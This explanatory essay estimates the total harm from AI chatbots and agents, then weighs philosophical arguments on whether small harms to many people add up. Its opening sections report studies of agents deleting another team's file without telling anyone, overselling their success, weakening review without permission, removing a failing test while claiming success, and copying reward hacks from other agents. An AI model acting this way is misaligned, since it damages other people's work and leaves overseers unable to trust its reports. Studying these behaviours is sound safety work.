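The security start-up Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from one company can differ greatly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report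 it.

Gray Swan wrote these scenarios to test for cheating, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real programming sessions. In a public collection of sessions, agents severely oversold their success 1.8% of the time and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission 1.9% of the time. To count as severe, the behaviour had to be flagrant or have significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. In one session, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests successfully.

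In sessions from Zhang's organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% for overselling and 0.0% for weakened oversight. The gap may reflect different models, tasks or ways of working, and it makes any total very uncertain. A million sessions would include 18,000 cases of severe overselling at the public rate but 1,000 at Transluce's.

The same shortcut repeated across many codebases could do more damage than an equal number of unrelated mistakes. If a model often disabled a security check to get programs to pass their tests, an attacker who discovered this pattern could break into many of those programs in the same way. An invented figure in one report could also spread to other reports that cite it.

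Agents can also copy shortcuts from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated without having seen another agent's work, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The instructions made cheating attractive, so the 33% isn't typical of ordinary work. A bad shortcut left in a shared codebase might therefore spread to later work even after a reviewer had rejected it.

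Evidence of actual damage is much scarcer. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 217 of which involve reward hacking. A language model rated 40.7% of all the reports as causing no real damage and 38.1% as causing minor, recoverable losses. Another 17.1% involved damage that took real effort or money to repair, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and they leave out flaws that people didn't notice.

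A hidden flaw in an agent may harm people who have never used it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that most of the 499 incidents they studied harmed people other than the user. They assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, so even a careful study of incidents can't show how much damage occurred.

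### The human alternative

How bad these error rates are depends on what people would otherwise rely on. The voting tests compared chatbots with official information, but most voters would otherwise ask a relative, search the web or call an election office. A 12% error rate would be poor for an election office but perhaps good for a relative. Human programmers also delete inconvenient tests and exaggerate their progress, but neither Gray Swan's published rates nor Zhang's include a human rate for the same tasks.

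A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and the same access to sources. It would also record when each admitted to not knowing, because an official who says "I'll check and ring you back" has avoided an error that a chatbot might make.

Even if a chatbot made mistakes only as often as people do, it could do more harm because it repeats the same mistakes to many users. A voter who gets a wrong deadline from one election official can check with another, but asking the chatbot again may produce the same wrong answer.

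### When many institutions use one model

The same difficulty arises when several organizations rely on one model. Suppose a bank, a landlord and a benefits office all use it to read applications, and it misreads documents from people whose names appear in two spellings. Those people can't avoid the problem by applying elsewhere.

Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization but leave society worse off than if the organizations had made independent, less consistent judgments.

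Sharing a model can concentrate errors on the same people without increasing the number of errors. If a model wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, five organizations using it could all reject the same 2%. Five organizations with the same error rate but unrelated faults would make just as many wrongful rejections, but almost nobody would be wrongly rejected by all five.

Evidence from hiring suggests that complete overlap has been rare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications to employers that used screening models from the company pymetrics. Of the applicants who made four applications, 10% were rejected every time. That figure alone doesn't show that shared models were the cause, because four independent decisions, each with a 56% rejection rate, would produce the same result. The study found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people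 applied to two employers through the same model.

Some researchers doubt that monoculture is a serious problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it makes applicants more likely to be rejected by every employer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a mathematical model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can change little even if the same few people lose out repeatedly. Language models could also produce more overlap than the hiring data show, because a few models serve many organizations.

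*Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. An organization could therefore give rejected applicants a second opinion by using a different model, but another product running on the same underlying model might repeat the original error.

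## Estimating the total harm

To estimate total harm from measured rates of flattery, persuasion and error, researchers also need to know how many people encounter the behaviour, how often it hurts them and how badly. These inputs are hard to find. Researchers know roughly how many people use the models, but mostly have to guess how many are harmed.

### Users, added risk and severity

The earlier formula added up the expected harm to every user separately. In practice it is easier to put similar users into groups:

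H = N₁ × Δp₁ × s₁ + N₂ × Δp₂ × s₂ + …

N₁ is the number of people in the first group who encounter the behaviour, and Δp₁ and s₁ are now that group's average added risk and severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies similar terms for AI agents in finance, and reduces severity in proportion to the chance that someone notices the damage in time and repairs it. If people catch half of a chatbot's errors in time and can undo 80% of those, the average severity falls by 40%.

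The number of users, more than a billion, is the term we know most accurately. Companies have also published a few estimates of prevalence. The added risk is mostly unknown, because experiments have measured attitudes and intentions rather than resulting harm, and a company's logs usually end when the user closes the chat. Doctors can rate the severity of some harms, such as a broken hip, but there is no agreed figure for others, such as a lost friendship.

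In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used public data to estimate how many conversations Americans have with chatbots each year about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They combined estimates of US user numbers with OpenAI's figures for how often such conversations occur and how often its models respond badly. They estimated that the conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number with a bad response grew by two thirds even though the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

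These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also apply results from deliberately difficult test conversations to all conversations on the subject, so they probably overstate the number of bad responses. Even with an exact count of bad responses, estimating the total harm would require knowing how much those responses raise the risk of injury and how severe the injuries are.

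### Choosing the baseline

The added risk depends on what the model is compared with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the harm to one person as

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is how well off the person ends up, u′ is how well off they would have been under an alternative, and d is a default, the level they could reasonably expect. Suppose a user ends up at 5 on some scale of well-being after following a flattering reply, would have reached 8 with a repaired model, and could reasonably have expected 7. The harm is 2, because falling short of an unusually good outcome doesn't count. A lower default would make the harm smaller, so an analyst has to defend the choice.

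Public health researchers make a similar comparison for whole populations. They calculate the attributable fraction, which is the risk in the population minus the risk among unexposed people, divided by the risk in the population. In the earlier example, where a flaw raises yearly injuries from 10 to 11 per million users, the fraction is 1/11, or about 9%.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that this fraction is the share of harm an intervention would prevent only if the intervention lowers the exposed group's risk to that of the unexposed and changes nothing else. A repair could therefore be expected to prevent 9% of injuries only if it met both conditions. Different interventions can also have different effects. For example, better diets and liposuction would not prevent the same number of the deaths attributed to obesity. The same is true of retraining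 a chatbot, adding a warning to it and withdrawing it. If it were withdrawn, some users would switch to another chatbot that flatters them just as much. An estimate of total harm should therefore specify the intervention it assumes.

### Rose's prevention paradox

The closest precedent for adding up slight harms comes from research on children's intelligence. In *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals*, Bellinger (2011) divided 25.5 million young American children into bands by blood lead level, multiplied the number in each band by the expected loss of IQ, and added the results to get a total loss of 22.9 million IQ points. The 90% of children with the least lead lost only about 0.4 to 1.3 points each, depending on the band, but they accounted for two thirds of the total. Children with brain tumours lost more than 12 points each, but such tumours are so rare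 that the total loss from them was about 37,000 points.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the general pattern decades earlier. As Vineis (2025) explains in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, many people at small risk can account for more cases of disease than a few people at high risk. A measure that greatly benefits the population may therefore offer little to each participant, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

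Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, tested the idea on about 30,000 people in England, using up to 29 years of health records. Even with the best-performing risk score, the 20% of people it rated at highest risk accounted for only 32% of later dementia cases.

The paradox doesn't hold for every harm. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise in that group. Harm from chatbots might follow either pattern. *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring harmful replies, describes social harm from language models as driven more by worst-case failures than by average behaviour, but it doesn't record what happened to users. Until someone measures those outcomes, an estimate should treat ordinary and vulnerable users separately.

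### Why a shared bias does not cancel

If a hundred million people each weigh a parcel on their own kitchen scales, some readings will be too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels out in the total. But if the factory set every scale to read slightly heavy, that shared error remains in the total. Correlation measures how closely errors move together. It is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the errors rise and fall exactly together.

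Suppose N users each make an independent error of typical size σ, equally likely to be positive or negative. The typical size of the sum is σ√N, because most of the errors cancel. A bias b that everyone shares adds N × b. With 100 million users,

independent errors of size 1: 1 × √100,000,000 = 10,000

shared bias of 0.01: 100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

Although the shared bias is a hundred times smaller than each person's own error, it adds up to a total a hundred times larger than the individual errors do. If any two users' errors have correlation ρ, the typical size of the sum is σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of users and σ is the standard deviation of each user's error. A correlation of 0.0001 raises it to about a million.

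This calculation applies to effects that can point in opposite directions, such as a push toward one party or the other. Injuries don't cancel, because one user's missed dose doesn't undo another's overdose. Correlation between injuries leaves the expected total unchanged but makes the actual total much less predictable. If a million people each run a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of injury per year, about a thousand are hurt every year. If they all rely on the same answer, and each year it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong in a way that injures them all, nobody is hurt in most years, but a million are hurt in a year when it is wrong.

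Copies of one model make very similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Consulting a different company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.

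Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. But this measure can exaggerate what the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss each outcome by the same amount. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, for instance because some questions are hard for everybody.

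Shared errors also do limited damage if people ignore them. Spiro did not detect any spread of the models' biases to the forecasts of a skilled online community. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and ordinary users may trust models more than these forecasters do.

### Where simple addition fails

Multiplying the number of conversations by an average risk assumes that a heavy user's hundredth conversation is as dangerous as the first. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intense use of companion chatbots, though the reports don't establish that the chatbots caused them. If harm grew with the square of the hours spent, one person chatting for ten hours would suffer ten times the combined harm of ten people chatting for an hour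 each.

Harm could also rise fastest at low levels of exposure. According to *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, children lost 3.9 IQ points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but only 1.9 more as it rose to 20 and another 1.1 as it rose to 30. Nobody knows how harm changes with chatbot use, so it is safer to group people by how much they use chatbots.

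Some harms have a tipping point. A shift in votes, for example, changes who wins an election only if it exceeds the margin. Its harm is better estimated from the chance that the whole shift changes the result than by adding up a small harm for each changed vote. If candidate A's lead is equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and +20 points, adding 0.04 points to that lead changes the winner in one election out of 1,000, and adding 1 point does so in one out of 40.

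An average can also hide a badly harmed minority. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore rates advice by its danger to a particular user, since a suggestion to take on debt is far riskier for someone without an income. Who is harmed can matter even when the total is the same. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority, and most people would object more to the second. They sketch a remedy that adds a penalty to the total whenever a group's average harm exceeds the population's by a set amount. Someone has to list the groups in advance, so a minority nobody thought of, such as lonely people who use chatbots at night, would get no protection.

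Adding estimates from separate studies can count the same injury twice. Attributable fractions for different causes often sum to more than 100%, as Levine explains, because either lower blood pressure or lower cholesterol might have prevented the same heart attack. Similarly, if a chatbot praises a user's plan to stop taking a medicine and invents a fact to support it, a study of sycophancy and a study of false statements could both count the resulting injury. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that assigns cases to combinations of causes, so that the shares sum to 100%.

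Finally, an analyst has to decide whether to count very small probabilities in full. Beckers and colleagues allow a weighting that treats very small risks as zero, as drivers tend to do with the risk of a fatal crash. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, this weighting would reduce 800 expected injuries to zero. It may describe how people feel about such risks, but it is a poor way to predict how many of them will be hurt. Whether harms to different people should be added together at all is a separate moral question.

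### Money, healthy life years and severity scales

Money is the most flexible unit because it can cover medical bills, bad investments and wasted hours. Economists can even put a price on lost IQ points, because IQ is related to lifetime earnings (Holtcamp, 2012, *Brain Tax*). But a measure based on earnings gives almost no weight to the harm done when a retired person loses touch with a daughter.

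Healthy life years work better for illness and injury. The loss is the number of years lost to early death plus the years lived in poor health, with each year in poor health weighted by how bad the condition is. A person who spends ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses two healthy years. This measure can still miss slight harms if they have no weight. According to *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, early estimates for lead and mercury counted a loss of IQ only if it took a child below 70, the cut-off for intellectual disability, so a fall from 100 to 97 was left out however many children it affected.

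Severity scales are quick to use but cannot produce a total. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates advice from 1 to 7 for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. On the severity scale, 7 means death or permanent disability and 2 means something like brief discomfort. These ratings rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so four cases of brief discomfort do not outweigh a death, even though their ratings add up to more than 7. Gomez and colleagues found that scales that rate each type of harm separately also leave no way to combine the ratings. They acknowledge that thresholds accommodate deaths and property damage more easily than diffuse harms.

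No single unit can measure all of these harms. A sensible estimate would first give the number of people harmed in each way, then express illness and injury in healthy life years lost and financial losses in money. Harm to elections and other institutions would need a separate entry.

### An illustrative estimate

The table estimates one year's harm from a hypothetical sycophantic model with a billion users, compared with a repaired model that offers several perspectives without taking sides. It covers damaged relationships among people who seek personal advice, and serious episodes of illness among people who already show signs of psychosis or mania. The second group's share of users, 0.07%, is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users. The user count is close to the real one, and all the other inputs are invented.

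| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People seeking personal advice** | 50 million (5%) | 100 million (10%) | 200 million (20%) |
| Added chance of a damaged relationship | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People harmed | 5,000 | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Healthy life years lost by each | 0.005 (2 days) | 0.02 (1 week) | 0.05 (18 days) |
| Years lost in this group | 25 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
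| **People with signs of psychosis or mania** | 700,000 (0.07%) | 700,000 (0.07%) | 700,000 (0.07%) |
| Added chance of a serious episode | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People harmed | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Healthy life years lost by each | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Years lost in this group | 7 | 210 | 7,000 |
| **Total healthy life years lost** | **32** | **2,210** | **107,000** |

The high total is more than 3,000 times the low one, mainly because the added risk is so uncertain. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising the added risk from low to high raises the total from 221 to 22,100 years. Doing the same with severity raises it from 570 to 5,700, and with the number of advice-seekers from 1,210 to 4,210. A more exact count of ChatGPT's users would therefore hardly narrow the range.

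Existing experiments don't establish how large the added risk is. Cheng's participants were less likely to apologize after a sycophantic reply, but nobody recorded how often failing to apologize does lasting damage to a relationship. Ibrahim's participants didn't blame the other person more after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one. The true figure could therefore be below the low case, or even zero.

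The low and high columns are also less likely than the middle one, because in them every uncertain input is at its extreme. If three inputs each had an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching their high values, all three would do so one time in a thousand. Mengesha and colleagues instead repeatedly draw each input at random from its plausible range and report how often each result occurs. A simpler option is to repeat the calculation with one doubtful assumption changed, as *Childhood lead exposure in France* does with the level of lead at which IQ begins to fall.

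Rose's paradox holds in the middle case, where the advice-seekers account for about 90% of the harm even though each of those harmed loses only a week. But if the added risk for people with signs of psychosis or mania were 1 in 100, that group would lose 2,100 years, slightly more than everyone else combined. A developer would need to know that risk to decide whether to change the model for all users or concentrate on protecting the most vulnerable.

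### Counting the benefits

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract any harm that AI prevents to find the net harm. Even a small benefit per person can offset most of the harm. Suppose sycophantic replies comfort one in ten of the 100 million advice-seekers, and the comfort is worth just under two hours of healthy life to each of them over the year. The total benefit would be about 2,000 years of healthy life, nearly as much as the harm in the middle case.

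A net figure does not show how much harm there is. Beckers and colleagues discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, yet doctors favour the first treatment. By Beckers's definition, the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. A rival definition, which compares each treatment with doing nothing, puts the figures at 0% and 10%. Two chatbots with the same net effect could also do different amounts of harm, so an estimate should list harms and benefits separately before giving the difference.

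The estimate should subtract only the comfort that a repair would remove. If a warm chatbot that didn't flatter its users kept 80% of the comfort, the repair would remove comfort equivalent to 400 healthy life years and prevent the loss of 2,210, for a net gain of 1,810.

The repair would still affect many people the flaw would never have hurt. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose warned about this disadvantage of population-wide measures, because everyone is exposed to the side effects while each person has only a small chance of benefiting. In the middle case, the repair would do more harm than good if each of the 100 million advice-seekers lost the equivalent of 12 minutes of healthy life a year because of it.

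## Whether small harms to many people add up morally

The estimates in the previous section treated 100,000 people who each lost a week of healthy life as roughly equivalent to 25 people who each lost 80 years. Some philosophers accept exchanges like this, but others reject them, especially when the smaller harm is trivial. The argument for adding has three steps:

1. Each small harm is bad.
2. The harms of different people add up, so more of them are worse.
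3. Therefore, enough small harms are worse than one great harm.

The conclusion also requires that the total can grow without limit. If each extra headache added only half as much badness as the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) would never exceed 2, no matter how many people had headaches. Critics can therefore reject the conclusion by denying that tiny harms matter, that harms to different people can be added together, or that the total can grow without limit.

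The view that small harms add up morally is hardest to defend when each harm is as small as a wasted minute. If a chatbot's wordy answers waste one minute of a billion people's time each, the total loss is about 1,900 years, or 24 lifetimes of 80 years. Anyone who adds up small harms without limit should consider this worse than one early death, a conclusion many people find absurd.

### Harms too small to notice

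Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that even unnoticeable effects matter. He imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice any single turn but ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects didn't matter, none of these torturers would be doing anything wrong.

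Parfit concluded that a person can mind a pain slightly more without being able to notice the difference. Someone might object that a pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice the change. The pain after each turn would then be no worse than before it. If "no worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one comparison to the next, the pain after a thousand turns would be no worse than at the start, which is plainly false. Someone who keeps the objection and gives up transitivity must still admit that a thousand unnoticeable changes can together produce agony.

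In 1984 Parfit preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes great suffering. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and appealed to what each torturer does alone, which is to add slightly to the pain of a thousand people. He imagined a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when lightning has already half-primed the machines. The victims suffer the same extra pain as they would if other torturers had done the priming, so Parfit thought the nephew's act was equally wrong. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that slightly strengthens a delusion does just as much harm whether an illness or other chatbots caused the rest of it.

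Parfit also held that spreading harm thinly is as bad as concentrating it, provided that the victims end up in the same condition. He recognized that a choice between one person's great suffering and many people's discomfort is different, because the harm is distributed differently among people. Each of the torturers' victims ends up in agony, whereas nobody who loses a minute ends up badly off. The torturers example therefore shows that tiny contributions matter when they build up in the same people, but not that a billion wasted minutes can outweigh a death.

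Trivial losses can also add up when everyone causes them. Parfit describes commuters who save time by driving instead of taking the bus, though each delays a thousand others by two seconds. A commuter delayed by a thousand drivers loses 33 minutes. The small delays from a wordy chatbot could add up similarly for someone who uses it dozens of times a day.

### Whether one contribution makes a difference

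Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have trouble explaining what is wrong with an act that seems to change nothing. Kagan replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that such an act may trigger a large change. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25, so the expected effect of the purchase is one more chicken ordered (1/25 × 25).

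Whether one shopper's purchase changes the butcher's order depends on the day's total, not on the shopper's place in the queue. The butcher orders a second crate when sales reach 50 chickens. If customers buy 67, the butcher would have ordered it even if one of them had stayed at home. If they buy exactly 50, any one of them could have prevented the second order. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is in a similar position, because one rating among millions will probably not change the next model but might.

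Budolfson (2018) rejects this defence in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), part of his argument is that supply chains contain buffers. A shopper who knows about them may have good reason to think that sales are far from any trigger, which makes the expected effect of a purchase smaller than the average effect. Kagan agrees that someone who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken would do no harm by buying the 67th, but he thinks shoppers normally lack such information.

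He also argues that every case of this kind has triggers, including the torture machine. The victim would say no if asked "Are you in pain?" at setting 0. If no setting felt different from the one before, the victim would still say no at setting 1,000, despite being in agony. At least one turn of the switch must therefore change how the victim feels.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that some collective harms have no trigger. "Pain" is a vague word, so a victim might start answering "yes" at one setting without feeling any different than at the setting before. Kagan had tried to rule this out by treating spontaneous reports as reliable evidence of how someone feels, but people classify borderline cases inconsistently.

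*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist answer. Either many contributions each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same. This follows from simple arithmetic. If V(k) is how bad things are after k turns, then

V(1,000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1,000) − V(999)]

If the total on the left is 1,000 units, the average turn adds one unit, even if many turns add nothing. The only way to avoid this result is to deny that V has an exact value at every setting. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* considers this possibility, arguing that there may be no fact about whether a particular contribution plays any part in the harm.

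This dispute matters more for individual users than for developers. A company that releases a model affects every conversation with one decision, so it in effect chooses between V(0) and V(1,000) and can't claim that its contribution made no difference.

### Headaches and lives

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough mild headaches could be worse than a death. He reasons that some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step is right and "worse than" is transitive, some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

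Anyone who rejects the conclusion but keeps transitivity must say which step fails. The step to death is the most likely candidate, because death takes away everything a person has. But if that step fails, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every conscious being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone can seriously believe that.

Giving up transitivity has a drawback too. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley choosing between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Without transitivity, the death could be better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death. Whichever the driver chose, another option would have been better.

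The philosopher Larry Temkin proposed a ceiling on the badness of minor pain. Two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. Norcross points out that this conflicts with another of Temkin's claims, that a slightly milder pain lasting twice as long is always worse. If that claim is true, a series of steps from torture to ever milder and longer pains raises the score each time, so a hangnail that lasts long enough must score more than 7. The ceiling is possible only if the claim is false for at least one pair of pains that feel almost alike.

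Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reached a similar conclusion from two judgments about risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. It also seems better for five million people to face that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

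The second judgment seems reasonable partly because each person who takes the risk also avoids a headache. People accept a similar trade-off when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. In the conclusion, however, one person dies to spare others their headaches. Someone who thinks it matters whether the harm and the benefit go to the same person can therefore accept the second judgment and reject the conclusion.

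### Objections from individuals

In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), Taurek rejected adding harms across people altogether. He wrote that "suffering is not additive in this way," since many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine. He applied the same reasoning to deaths. The philosopher Michael Otsuka notes that if a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others, Taurek recommends giving everyone an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin.

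*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) summarizes another of Taurek's arguments, about a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. Taurek argues that the arm's owner may save the arm instead of the life, and that bystanders ought to do the same as the owner ought to do, so they have no duty to save the life either. An obvious reply is that people have a special reason to protect their own arms, and bystanders don't share it.

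Taurek's position has an awkward consequence for scattered harms. If a developer had time to repair only one of two flaws, and one injured 800 people while the other injured 50 different people equally badly, the larger number of victims would be no reason to choose the first flaw. Taurek could still recommend repairing either flaw if the repair would benefit its victims and leave no one worse off.

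T. M. Scanlon takes a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong, roughly, if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Objections must come from individuals, so a million people can't combine their slight objections into a strong one.

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on a worker named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes, and the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues should rescue him immediately, whether the audience is one million or a hundred million. No viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of agony.

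The number of people harmed can still matter when the harms are equally serious. Scanlon argues that if a rescuer can save either one person or two others, ignoring the second of the two would treat that person's life as making no difference. His theory can therefore explain why a developer should first repair the flaw that injures 800 people.

Anyone who refuses to add up small harms must also refuse to add up small benefits. In the previous section's middle case, repairing a sycophantic model would prevent 700 serious episodes of illness, but might do more harm than good if each of 100 million people lost the equivalent of 12 minutes of healthy life as a result. Someone following Scanlon's approach would disregard the 12-minute losses and favour the repair. A company that dismisses trivial harms because they fall on separate people can't consistently use the convenience of millions to justify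 serious illness in a few.

### Adding only the stronger claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle view between adding up all claims and adding up none. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", allows for both judgments. A person's claim to be helped counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the claims that count and helps the side with the larger total.

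Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests that a claim is strong enough to count if one could sympathize with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can understand why someone facing life in bed might put avoiding that ahead of saving a stranger's life, but not why someone with a headache would put relieving it first.

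The principle can make a choice depend on harms that are the same on both sides. Suppose, with invented scores, that a death scores 100, a broken leg 12 and a sprained ankle 2, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. Ten sprains then outweigh one broken leg by 20 to 12. Now suppose each side also includes one death. The sprains no longer count, because 2 is less than a tenth of 100, but the broken leg still does. The side with the broken leg now outweighs the other by 112 to 100, although the two deaths seem to cancel out.

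The principle also allows the steps between neighbours in Norcross's sequence but not the comparison between its ends, so it can't rank all the outcomes from best to worst. Defenders must accept that the right choice between two options can depend on who else needs help. Even so, a middle view between adding up all harms and adding up none has wide appeal, and according to *On Limited Aggregation*, Otsuka has also argued for one.

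The table applies the four approaches to three patterns of diffuse harm, judging people by what actually happens to them.

| | A minute wasted for each of a billion people | 800 scattered serious injuries | Serious harm that builds up in one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding everything** (Norcross) | A loss of 1,900 years, which could outweigh a death | 800 times as bad as one equal injury | Counts in full |
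| **No adding across people** (Taurek) | A billion separate losses of a minute | 800 serious harms, but the number doesn't decide whom to help | Counts in full |
| **Individual objections** (Scanlon) | A billion weak objections, which can't outweigh one strong one | 800 strong objections, whose number can break a tie | One strong objection |
| **Adding relevant claims** (Voorhoeve) | Adds up against other minor losses but not against a death | Adds up even against deaths, if the injuries are severe enough | One strong claim |

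The four approaches differ most on harms as small as a wasted minute. Scattered serious injuries matter under all four, because each victim has a strong claim. Someone can therefore take most of the gravest diffuse harms seriously without believing that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

Harm to shared institutions is harder to classify. If a biased model changes an election result, some citizens may lose healthcare or legal protection, which gives them strong individual claims. Others may be harmed only slightly, through their interest in fair elections. Adding up all the harms would count those slight ones, but Scanlon's approach would give them little weight against a serious harm to one person.

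### Prospects and victims

In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million flaw, each user faces little risk beforehand, but about 800 end up seriously injured. Anyone who judges such harms by individual objections therefore needs to decide whether to consider people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or what happened to the victims (ex post).

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for Scanlon's theory. Judging policies by their outcomes makes the risks of most public policies hard to justify. Building roads, for example, will eventually lead to somebody's death, and that person's objection is stronger than any driver's objection to a slower journey. Judging policies by people's prospects avoids this problem but makes it unclear how the theory differs from a cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains and losses.

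The choice between judging by prospects and judging by outcomes affects whether known victims take priority over statistical ones, whom nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a developer can repair only one of two flaws before releasing a model. One will certainly injure a particular user, whose unusual software triggers it. The other gives each of five million users a one-in-a-million risk of the same injury. Judging by prospects favours the known user, while judging by outcomes favours the five million, because about five of them will probably be injured and the chance that none will is less than 1%.

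If the developer then learned the names of the five, their prospects would become as bad as the known user's, and a developer judging by prospects could favour them instead. Yet the five would suffer the same injuries whether or not anyone knew their names. This is a good reason not to base the choice on whether the victims can be identified, even though a named victim usually arouses more sympathy.

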